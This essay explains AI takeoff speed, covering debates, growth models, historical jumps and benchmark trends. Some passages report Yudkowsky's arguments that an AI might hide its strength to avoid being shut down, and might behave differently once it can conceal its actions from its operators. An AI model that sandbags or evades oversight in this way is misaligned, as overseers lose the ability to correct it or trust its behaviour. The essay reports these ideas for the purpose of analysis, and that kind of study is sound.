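# AI takeoff speed: sudden jumps, self-accelerating research and the friction of adoption

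## What "takeoff speed" means and how it is measured

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the world go from modest to transformative. Takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. It is separate from timelines, the field's term for when human-level AI arrives. A person can expect human-level AI in 2060 and a takeoff of one week, or human-level AI next year and a takeoff of thirty years. Planners care about takeoff speed because a takeoff spread over years gives people time to test systems somewhat below human level, watch how they fail and bring in governments, while in a takeoff of days people would have to rely on safeguards they had already built.

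### A short history

The idea of an AI takeoff is older than the term. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later idea of a technological singularity to Good's 1965 paper. His argument applies equally well to an explosion that takes an afternoon and one that takes a century, and much of the later debate is about how long it would take.

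In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.) Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building on one another's work over decades. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later Astral Codex Ten post about the dispute.

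The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined slow, moderate and fast takeoff by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As summarised by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI safety researcher Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slow takeoff was more likely, because people usually build a slightly worse version of something first. But by "slow" he means a few years of explosive growth followed by something faster still, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Two people who expect the same timeline may therefore disagree about whether takeoff is slow because they are using different definitions.

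### Jumps, calendar time and who moves

The words "fast" and "slow" run together at least three questions, and an answer to one of them settles very little about the others.

One aspect of takeoff speed is whether progress jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what the earlier trend predicted. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same improvement, so a system that delivers ten years of expected progress in one release is a ten-year jump. Progress can return to its old rate after a jump, and it can also be fast without one. An ability that doubles steadily every month grows 4,096-fold in a year.

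*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes rapid but smooth progress as "continuous, but fast". It applies the term to world output over the last 10,000 years, which fits a single accelerating curve even though the Industrial Revolution looks like an explosion on the scale of millennia. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, similarly distinguishes the "sudden emergence" of AGI from an "explosive aftermath".

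Measuring takeoff in calendar time is a separate question, and it requires choosing a start and an end. The start could be the first AI able to transform the economy, the first that triples the pace of research, or the first that makes the best human scientists obsolete, and each choice gives a different length for the same history. A takeoff can be short without a sudden jump or an AI that redesigns itself. Suppose that an economy-transforming AI takes 3 × 10³³ computing operations to train and a superintelligence (an AI far beyond the best humans) takes 10³⁴. A developer whose training runs grow a little more than threefold a year would cross that gap in a year.

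Another question is whether one project would pull ahead or the whole world would advance together. Hanson raised it in 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to improve the tools again, keep the results to itself, and expand suddenly once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Its nearest real counterpart, he thought, was the team of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build such a self-improving tool set, and in 1968 he showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and that information leaks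 keep the leader from getting far ahead. In their recorded exchange, Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart lacked "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of improvement. He suggested calling the issue "Local vs. Global Takeoff".

That label is worth keeping because takeoff speed doesn't determine whether one project gets far ahead of the rest. Dozens of firms that copy one another could all make large gains within months, and a single secretive government project could pull away from everyone else over fifteen years.

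### Ability and its effects

Takeoff speed also depends on what is being measured. Capability takeoff is measured by what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them. Economic takeoff is measured by output, growth or the share of work that AI does. The slides of *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* draw nearly the same distinction, between how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level and how quickly its impact on the world increases.

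*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), places deployment between capability and the transformation of society. It also cites a 2023 survey that shows how far apart AI researchers place the first and last of these stages. The median respondent expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2047, and the full automation of labour in 2116, sixty-nine years later. The exact gap is unreliable, because rewording a question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, but a shift of that size would still leave a gap of about half a century.

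### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano wanted a definition that could one day be checked against data, so he chose world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year. He thought it was a good indicator of other large effects, including military ones. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four years must end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise, a four-year period that included the one-year doubling would count, and even a sudden takeoff would be classed as slow. He added a matching prediction that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one.

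The arithmetic is short. An economy that doubles in T years grows each year by

g = 2^(1/T) − 1.

World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, growing about 2.8 percent a year. Doubling in eight years takes annual growth of about 9 percent, in four years about 19 percent, in two years about 41 percent and in one year 100 percent. Growth need not be steady over the four-year window. Four years of 5, 10, 25 and 40 percent growth multiply output by 2.02, so takeoff counts as slow even if output doubles the next year. Four years of 3, 3, 5 and 10 percent multiply it by only 1.23, so if output doubles in the fifth year, takeoff counts as fast. The test therefore shows whether the economy goes through an intermediate stage, in which growth is far faster than any in the historical record but still slow enough for people to live through and react to.

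Christiano added, surprisingly, that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger and earlier impact on the world. If superintelligence arrives in 2040, say, then in a slow takeoff weaker AI has already doubled the economy by 2039, and everybody knows that something enormous is happening. In a fast takeoff, 2039 looks much like 2035.

Yudkowsky called this wording disingenuous in a live commentary on the essay, published with a conversation between him and Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He objected that the two camps do not expect superintelligence to arrive at the same time. He said people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects at a later date than people who expect a fast one, and early only relative to superintelligence, which they also expect late. In his version of the graph, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and peaks later.

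He is right that "slow takeoff" does not imply AI will change the world in an earlier year than it would under "fast takeoff". Christiano's gloss still works as a claim about order, which is that the world will already be in upheaval when the most powerful systems arrive. For someone deciding what to prepare for, the order may matter more than the year.

### The case against output as the yardstick

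Yudkowsky's deeper complaint is that AI progress may not show up in output until it is too late to matter. In that commentary, he mainly expects growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. If an AI that consumes the solar system in a few days counts as the first one-year doubling, he readily agrees that no four-year doubling will precede it. The obstacles he sees along the way are largely legal and bureaucratic. He points out that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait is for permission, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds almost nothing to output. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also gives his argument that an AI has reason to look weaker than it is if it expects humans to shut it down when they learn its strength. In either case, AI ability could rise smoothly without showing up in the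 output figures.

The objection does not depend on extinction within seconds. Output grows after people have built factories, tested products and displaced firms that have already paid their fixed costs. Political or military power can change hands faster than that, and an AI too expensive to replace many workers might still be worth buying for a government or a faction. European expansion is a partial precedent. By 1700 European powers held much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output was still close to its old trend; growth picked up strongly only around 1850. This is only one case, and the conquests took two centuries, but it shows that the distribution of power can shift, perhaps for good, well before growth accelerates.

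A third difficulty is purely arithmetical. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI can be a tiny part of the economy for years, growing steadily, and then swamp the rest within a year or two. Suppose AI and people are perfect substitutes, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Set human output at 1, hold it there, and let AI output multiply by r every year. Total output first doubles within a year once AI output, a, satisfies

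1 + ra = 2(1 + a), that is, a = 1/(r − 2).

With r = 3, the one-year doubling starts at a = 1, when AI produces as much as all of humanity. Four years earlier AI output was 1/81, so total output almost doubled over those four years, from 1.01 to 2. A little ordinary human growth makes up the difference, so takeoff counts as slow. With r = 10, the one-year doubling starts at a = 1/8, and total output rose by only an eighth over the four years before it. Takeoff therefore counts as fast, even though AI output grew steadily at tenfold a year, without a jump.

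The threshold of a yearly tripling comes from a reply to that post, evidently by Christiano himself. He wrote that AI output was probably growing faster than that, and he put the chance of a fast takeoff by his own test at 40 to 50 percent, up from 30 percent when he wrote the essay. Most of this probability was for outcomes close to the boundary, and he gave a truly abrupt leap less than 10 percent. He expected the real economy to be slower than the model because people and AI working together produce more than the sum of what each produces alone. A commenter replied that this effect was small enough to ignore, but that believing otherwise would make a slow takeoff look likely. Christiano thought the biggest question was probably how much revenue advanced AI would earn before it became transformative. He also conceded that some ways of measuring output would probably show a fast takeoff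 and others a slow one, depending on how one values AI research against other mental work. This is a weakness in the test, especially since he expected the outcome to fall near the boundary.

Price indices also make real output a poor measure of large technological gains, because statisticians calculate it using the cost of a basket of goods. If a basket costs 100 and half of it becomes ten times cheaper while the other half stays the same, the basket now costs 55, and the same spending buys 82 percent more of it. If that half becomes ten thousand times cheaper instead, the basket costs almost exactly 50, and the same spending buys 100 percent more. The technological gain is a thousand times larger in the second case, but measured output is only about 10 percent higher than in the first.

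The doubling test is still useful despite these problems. World economic growth of 19 percent a year would be impossible to overlook, and a laboratory can't produce it by training a model on the test questions, as it could with a benchmark score. The test measures economic takeoff fairly well but capability takeoff poorly, and much of the disagreement over it comes from people using it to measure both.

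### Other yardsticks

An alternative is to measure the share of tasks that AI can do. A common version counts the time from AI that could do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. This tracks AI's ability more closely than output does, but the result depends on which tasks one counts. If AI automates AI research before the wider economy, measuring from 20 to 100 percent of research tasks starts the takeoff earlier and may make it longer. The measure ignores adoption, since a task counts as automatable even if every firm still pays a person to do it. It also treats the list of tasks as fixed, although new technology keeps adding to it, and a percentage doesn't show how much may depend on the last few tasks.

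Benchmark indices, which merge scores on many tests into one scale, track ability directly and update with every new model. Single tests quickly become less useful. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes them, and that test questions leak into training data. An index can stay useful longer by adding harder tests, but its points have no natural meaning, and it would miss the thresholds at which ability starts to matter. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a third-tier journal and going from 66 to 200 changes all of society, but a scale that counts triplings would show the same gain in both years.

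A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Length is measured as the time a skilled human would need, a unit that is meaningful outside the laboratory. Sarma and colleagues list such measures among the indicators worth watching in real time. The usual success rate is lenient, since few employers would trust a worker who fails half the time to work unsupervised. The tasks must be well defined enough for someone to time and score, which excludes much ordinary work. There is also almost no evidence for estimating time horizons beyond the longest task in the set. Like the other ability measures, time horizons don't measure how much a system is used.

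Anyone who predicts a fast or slow takeoff therefore needs to give separate answers for AI capability and the economy. *AGI is not a milestone* gives the slowest pair of answers. It argues that no capability threshold has special significance, that AGI will have no immediate impact, and that even a long-run transformation of the economy is uncertain. In the table below, capability growth is fast if AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a year or less, and economic change is fast if world output doubles in one year without an earlier four-year doubling.

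| | Fast economic change | Slow economic change |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast capability** | Yudkowsky, in Yudkowsky and Christiano: output on trend, then an abrupt end | No clear advocate; an AI far beyond human level that law, cost or secrecy keeps out of most of the economy |
| **Slow capability** | *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, as a possibility: steady progress that output shows only at the last moment | Christiano, over years; *AGI is not a milestone*, over much longer, if at all |

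## The falling object: when a push outruns friction and when it does not

A dropped object is a simple model of how the forces that speed up AI progress combine with those that hold it back. Gravity pulls the object down with a steady force. Air resistance is weak at first but grows as the object speeds up, until it balances gravity and the object falls at a constant speed, its terminal velocity. In the analogy, the distance fallen is how far a technology has come, in ability or in use, and the speed is how much further it gets each year. Gravity stands for whatever drives the technology forward, such as investment and competition, and air resistance stands for friction, meaning costs, reorganisation, rules, habits and opposition.

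### A skydiver's speed

For an object of mass m falling at speed v,

m dv/dt = mg − cv².

Here dv/dt is the acceleration, g is the acceleration that gravity alone would produce (9.8 metres per second, every second), and c depends on the object's size and shape and on the density of the air. The object stops speeding up when cv² equals mg, so its terminal velocity is v_t = √(mg/c). If it starts from rest, its speed after t seconds is

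v = v_t tanh(gt/v_t),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is a function that rises steeply from 0 and flattens out just below 1.

A skydiver falling face down has a terminal velocity of about 55 metres per second. In a vacuum she would reach that speed in 5.6 seconds. In air she is falling at about 42 metres per second after 5.6 seconds and 53 after 11.2. Her acceleration drops from 9.8 metres per second squared at the start to 4.1 and then 0.7 at those two times.

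The skydiver's acceleration fades, but she never slows down, and she falls farther in the twelfth second than in any second before it. A technology at terminal velocity would likewise advance as fast each year as it ever had. Adoption slows only if there is a ceiling, as in an S-curve, where growth slows because few potential users are left. If the share of firms using AI rose from zero by five percentage points a year, it would reach 100 percent after twenty years and stop there, even if friction never increased.

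Speed can also fall if friction increases. A parachute that makes c a hundred times larger cuts terminal velocity to a tenth, from 55 metres per second to 5.5. Denser air also slows a fall, but more gradually. Felix Baumgartner, who jumped from 39 kilometres up in 2012, reached about 380 metres per second in the thin upper air and slowed down as the air thickened. A new law might slow AI abruptly, like a parachute, and a technology that had spread quickly through software firms might meet more friction in hospitals and courts.

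Friction can also increase within research itself. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen. Allen argued that the more deeply people study a natural system such as the mind, the more specialised knowledge they need for each further step. This friction depends on how far research has progressed, regardless of its speed.

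### Four shapes of progress

Constant speed is one of four shapes progress can take. The table compares them for a technology that starts at level 1 and initially improves by 0.1 a year. In runaway growth, the yearly gain is proportional to the square of the level. In exponential growth, it is proportional to the level, and at constant speed it stays at 0.1. Saturation here is an S-curve with a ceiling of 10.

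| | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 20 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Runaway growth** | 1.25 | 2.0 | 10 | infinite at year 10 | n/a |
| **Exponential growth** | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 148 |
| **Constant speed** | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| **Saturation** | 1.22 | 1.62 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 9.7 |

Runaway growth reaches infinity at a definite date because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, and all of them together take 10. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defines a technological singularity as a level of technology that tends to infinity as time approaches a finite date. It adds that growth can be explosive without reaching infinity at a finite date. An exponential that doubles every month, for example, is explosive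 by ordinary standards but still finite on every date.

Walsh points out that an AI system's intelligence could saturate even if the system kept improving itself forever. If the first improvement adds 1 unit of intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the last, the total gain never exceeds 2 units.

The shape of a growth curve also depends on the scale. Exponential growth accelerates on an ordinary scale but moves at constant speed on one that counts doublings. Runaway growth reaches infinity on the same date on both scales.

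The best-known runaway curve describes human population. In 1960, *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fitted a curve to the previous two thousand years of population growth and extrapolated it to an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* gives their equation, in which growth is proportional to roughly the square of the population, as in the table's top row. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* explained that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population. In 1994, about halfway to the date, the actual population was ahead of the curve. In early October 2026, some thirty years later and five weeks before the date, the curve gives well above a trillion people, about two hundred times the actual population of a little over eight billion. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*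 finds runaway growth of the same form from about 1700 onwards, but with the population becoming infinite in 2030.

The opposite mistake is to expect growth to level off too soon. In the table, exponential growth and saturation are almost the same for the first five years but differ fifteenfold by year 50. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve) collects forecasts that made this mistake. Year after year, forecasters expected solar installations to level off, but the growth continued. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to measurements of AI time horizons and predicted a flattening, but the next model did not fit that prediction. These examples were chosen because they failed, so they don't show how often such predictions come true. The post also describes a case where growth did stop. The airspeed record kept rising as better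 engines replaced those that had levelled off. It stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, when the last generation of engine reached its limit and nobody paid for a successor.

The post recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has, for someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend. In the post's version, a trend that is A years old has an A/(A + s) chance of lasting another s years. If the current era of AI began in 2019, A is seven, so the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 percent. This is a reasonable default, but people do know something about chip supply, power and money, and they should use that knowledge.

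Even when the curve in a detailed model of AI progress flattens, it may not be a forecast of a ceiling. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a model whose curves level off at the end. He told Astral Codex Ten that this was partly because hardware and software approach fundamental limits, and partly because he had left out robots that build more robots and chips.

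### When the push grows too

The analogy with a falling object breaks down at gravity, which pulls a skydiver just as hard at 50 metres per second as at 5. AI that does AI research adds to the force behind AI research, so the push may grow as progress speeds up. A more general equation allows for this:

dv/dt = av^p − cv^q.

Here v is the speed of progress, a and c are the strengths of the push and the friction when v is 1, and the exponents p and q set how steeply each grows as v rises. For the falling object, p is 0 and q is 2.

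If q is larger than p, friction eventually catches up and the speed settles at

(a/c)^(1/(q−p)).

With a = 1, c = 0.1, p = 1.5 and q = 2, the push equals the friction at a speed of 100. At a speed of 50, the push is 354 and the friction is 250, so progress speeds up. At 200, the push is 2,828 and the friction is 4,000, so progress slows down.

If p is larger than both q and 1, the balance point becomes a threshold, at (c/a)^(1/(p−q)). With a = 0.1, c = 1, p = 2 and q = 1.5, it is also 100. Progress that starts at a speed of 99 dies away, while progress that starts at 101 becomes infinitely fast in 0.86 units of time, and progress that starts at 200 does so in 0.10. These times are finite because p exceeds 1. If p is larger than q but no larger than 1, speed above the threshold grows without limit but is finite at any given time. No real process reaches infinity, so a runaway in the equation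 means that progress accelerates until it hits something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of energy.

The dispute about takeoff speed is therefore partly about whether the push or the friction grows faster. A sceptic who lists obstacles to AI has shown that c is above zero, which nobody denies, but still has to argue that q exceeds p. An enthusiast who shows that AI speeds up AI research still has to argue that the push outgrows the friction. Models of AI research express much the same comparison as a single number, the returns to research, with progress accelerating when it is above one. Nobody has measured p or q for AI, so the equation helps to sort arguments but can't be used to predict dates.

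In this model, a takeoff can be very fast even if friction eventually stops the acceleration. In the example that settles at 100, doubling the push raises the final speed to 400, and lowering q from 2 to 1.75 raises it to 10,000. Early observations may not reveal whether friction will eventually stop the acceleration. In the same example, the acceleration keeps rising until the speed passes 56, so progress looks like a runaway for more than half of the climb.

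Equations of this type have a record outside AI. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, wrote one for the population N of a city:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N.

In the model, a city of N inhabitants has resources Y₀N^β. It spends R on maintaining each inhabitant and E on adding a new one. Upkeep is the friction, and it grows in proportion to population, so its exponent is 1. When β is below 1, the city grows along an S-curve to a fixed size. When β equals 1 and resources exceed upkeep, it grows exponentially. When β is above 1, a city above a threshold size grows toward infinite size in finite time, and a city below it collapses. Across real cities of different sizes, the measured exponents are below 1 for infrastructure, such as 0.83 for road surface in Germany, and above 1 for the products of social contact, such as 1.12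 for total wages and 1.27 for new patents in the United States.

Since resources run short before any city becomes infinite, Bettencourt and colleagues concluded that a growing city needs major innovations to reset the equation, each sooner than the last. New York City has grown in successively shorter bursts, which is consistent with this. The weak point is that most of their exponents come from comparing many cities at one time, while the equation describes one city growing over many years, and the exponents may differ between the two.

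Leicht's *Homeostatic AI Progress* makes the most direct argument that friction grows with the speed of AI progress. ("Homeostatic" means self-regulating, like body temperature.) He expects faster progress to strain the organisations that build AI, shift scarce computing power from research to serving customers, and provoke a stronger public backlash. These frictions begin in the economy, but he thinks they also affect research, because developers need visible results to attract the investment the next system requires.

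Leicht ends by invoking Amontons' first law, under which friction between solid surfaces grows in proportion to the load. The law of air resistance suits his argument better because air resistance rises with speed. Friction between solids hardly depends on speed, so a constant push strong enough to overcome it will keep accelerating the object indefinitely. The process regulates itself only if friction rises with speed faster than the push does. Leicht in effect concedes this when he writes that readers who accept the case for a software-driven intelligence explosion may not find his model persuasive.

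The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan prefers the image of a speed limit. In slides for a World Bank conference, he argues that adoption happens at human speed, and that it limits innovation because AI now has to learn from being used. This is a stronger claim than terminal velocity, because a true speed limit stays the same however hard the engine pushes, while a falling object with four times the weight and the same shape reaches twice the final speed. A speed limit corresponds to a very large q in the equation. If p is 0, doubling the push raises the final speed by 41 percent when q is 2, but by only 7 percent when q is 10.

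Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, also argues that friction grows. In the Marginal Revolution post *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he says that the stronger AI becomes, the more tightly other factors such as energy, regulation and slow institutions constrain the result. Tighter constraints reduce the gain from each further improvement in AI, but they don't by themselves stop the total gain from rising.

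The equation also leaves out delays in friction. Air resistance responds to speed instantly, while legislatures, courts and power companies can take years. If friction arrives late, progress, unlike a skydiver in still air, can overshoot the speed at which the forces would balance and then slow sharply.

### Everest, a speedboat and a backyard

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares AI progress to skiing down Mount Everest. Every point on the mountain is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the descent is still fast and terrifying. He was describing Davidson's forecast that AI will go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs to all of them in about three years. The image suits progress that is fast without jumps, but a mountain's shape is fixed, whereas AI that improves AI research would steepen its own slope. The comparison also leaves out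 friction and the difference between what AI could do and what people use it for.

Arrival time also depends on distance, not only speed. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, which is fast but still a long way from land. It argues that people will have to make several more breakthroughs before AI can lead its own improvement. Similarly, we can't infer the height of a drop from the falling object's terminal velocity.

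Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, describes AI as "some Star Trek technology" that fell into our backyard, and asks how long people will take to fit it together with everything else they do. In this picture, the technology is already astonishing when it arrives, and all the delay comes afterwards. Cowen says his view doesn't rest on pessimism about what AI can do. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to yearly economic growth. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) shows him giving the same estimate in June 2026, with growth of about 2.5 percent instead of 2. Over thirty years, that would make the economy about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise have been.

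Alexander's image is about capability and Cowen's is about the economy, so both could be right. The backyard image omits that the object keeps changing after it lands. Its owners may have to start fitting it in again with each new version, which would slow them down, or a later version may be able to do much of the fitting itself.

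## Do abilities arrive in jumps?

After a long run of AI models, each a little better than the last, one might be able to do things that none of the others could do at all. Yudkowsky expects something like this, while Christiano thinks it unlikely. Most of the arguments on either side go back to their exchanges.

### Chimpanzees, aeroplanes and nuclear piles

Yudkowsky's main evidence is the human brain. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sets out his argument, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again from chimpanzee to human. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-2, and generated better text. By analogy, developers might repeat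 that step several times with modest results, then repeat it once more and get something that can take over the world.

The post also gives a rough timescale for the comparison. Humans and chimpanzees have been separate for about seven million of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history, counted from the mid-1950s, is about one year. The post calls the comparison very forced, and it is not a sound basis for planning.

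Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for making tools or doing science. When nobody is optimising a quantity, a small change can produce a huge gain in it. The post compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions. AI companies do care about usefulness, so they should take such easy gains early.

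Yudkowsky accepts that deliberate work on general ability should change the curve somewhat. But he argues that because few genes separate humans from chimpanzees, some small changes to a mind must make it capable in many fields at once, and that AI developers could stumble on such a change too.

Christiano's argument is stronger for ordinary products, and Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzee example deserves little weight. But part of AI training resembles evolution more than Christiano's reply suggests. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and skills such as arithmetic and translation emerge as by-products, which can jump for the reason he gives. His reply therefore supports smooth progress in the abilities that companies measure and sell, but does not rule out jumps in abilities that nobody is watching.

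Another argument for a jump is that AI may lack one crucial insight. The Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew, and they didn't do it by quadrupling the wingspan of one that had failed. Yudkowsky adds that a year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano replies that a slightly worse but still useful version of a technology usually comes first.

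The aeroplane partly supports both views. Powered flight began on a single day in December 1903, but the longest flight that day lasted 59 seconds and covered 260 metres. Two years later the Wrights flew 39 kilometres. As Christiano expects, a worse version came before the better one, although both came after the breakthrough. Bitcoin was also nearly worthless for its first year. Finding a missing insight changes the world abruptly only if the first working version is already powerful, as the atomic bomb was.

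Christiano also argues that few large gains remain in crowded fields, because if a simple change would make a product ten times better, one of many competing teams will already have made it. AlphaGo, the Go program that Yudkowsky cites as a break in the trend, fits this quite well. Few people had put serious money into Go before Google's DeepMind did, while chess programs, which had many rival builders, improved gradually. The argument is weaker for an insight that is worth nothing until it is complete. It also applies more to how far one firm can get ahead of the others than to how far they can all advance in the same month.

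Yudkowsky's best argument concerns thresholds. In a nuclear pile, a stack of uranium and graphite, each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split others. Let k be the average number of new splits that each one causes. Over a thousand generations, a burst of activity shrinks to about a 23,000th of its size if k is 0.99, but grows 21,000-fold if k is 1.01. The first pile to become critical, meaning that k reached 1, did so in a Chicago squash court in 1942. Yudkowsky points out that an almost-critical pile existed about an hour earlier, but it produced no useful power. In such cases a slightly worse version does come first, but it gives no warning of the jump.

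But Enrico Fermi's team in the squash court measured the neutrons as they added each layer and predicted roughly which layer would start the reaction, so it did not surprise them. A threshold surprises people who don't know what to measure, and researchers have not agreed on an equivalent of k for AI.

An AI's behavior may change suddenly even if its abilities grow gradually. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators. It has a strong reason to behave, because they would catch it if it didn't. An AI that can hide everything lacks that reason, so it might act completely differently while scoring almost the same on any test.

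### Counting jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts tried to find out how often technologies have advanced in sudden jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the span of bridges and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers mostly chose trends in which they or others suspected a jump. They extrapolated each trend from its earlier data and measured each jump by how many years of progress on that trend it equaled.

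Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, show how the measure works. The first one, discovered in 1911, worked at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. By 1986 the record temperature had reached about 35 degrees, a gain of roughly 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new ceramic reached 93. At the old rate, that 58-degree gain would have taken about 140 years, which is also the figure AI Impacts gives.

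AI Impacts found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress on at least one measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge and the first intercontinental missile. Nuclear weapons were the most extreme case, about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar, because the first bombs were so expensive.

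About a third of the trends contained at least one of these very large jumps. The researchers went looking for jumps, so that figure is at best an upper limit on the share among trends picked at random. Across all the years of data, each trend averaged about one large jump per thousand years. Some of the ten were by-products of the kind Christiano describes. The Paris Gun of 1918 broke the altitude record for man-made objects by a wide margin, but the German army had built it to shell a distant city, and nobody had been competing to fire shells high.

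The study is good evidence that technology sometimes jumps ahead by a century's worth of progress. Such jumps are rare, so anyone who predicts one for AI needs a specific reason.

### Smooth causes, sudden effects

One specific reason needs no missing insight. Suppose that a task has n steps, that an AI system gets each step right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the result. Its chance of success is

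p^n.

On a 50-step task, increasing p from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the success rate from about 0.5 percent to about 60 percent. The table also shows a shorter and a longer task.

| Chance of getting each step right | 5 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.90** | 59% | 0.5% | 0% | 20% |
| **0.99** | 95% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 52% |
| **0.999** | 99.5% | 95% | 60.6% | 85% |

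On the 50-step task alone, the system goes from useless to fairly good in a single generation, but its average score across all three tasks rises by about the same amount each time. Each tenfold cut in the error rate also makes the longest task that the system completes in half of its attempts about ten times longer, from 7 steps to 69 and then to 693.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system never corrects one. A system that learns to correct its own mistakes could improve on every long task at once, even if p stayed the same. That would be closer to a real jump, since the improvement would show up across many tests.

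*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored close to chance and models above a certain size suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had created most of the jumps. In one large collection of tests, over 92 percent of the supposed jumps appeared under two scoring methods that gave no partial credit. When they counted the correct digits in a sum instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

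The jumps do come from all-or-nothing scoring, but they still matter, because that scoring is often the right way to measure whether a system is useful. An accountant, for example, can't use a total with one wrong digit. A model can therefore improve smoothly and still become useful suddenly.

### Single tests and the combined index

Results from 2025 and 2026 show the same contrast on a larger scale. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The best AI system scored 0.5 percent around the test's release in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation's later results pages list 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025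 to 98 percent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). However, the research group Epoch AI corrected the problem set between those dates.

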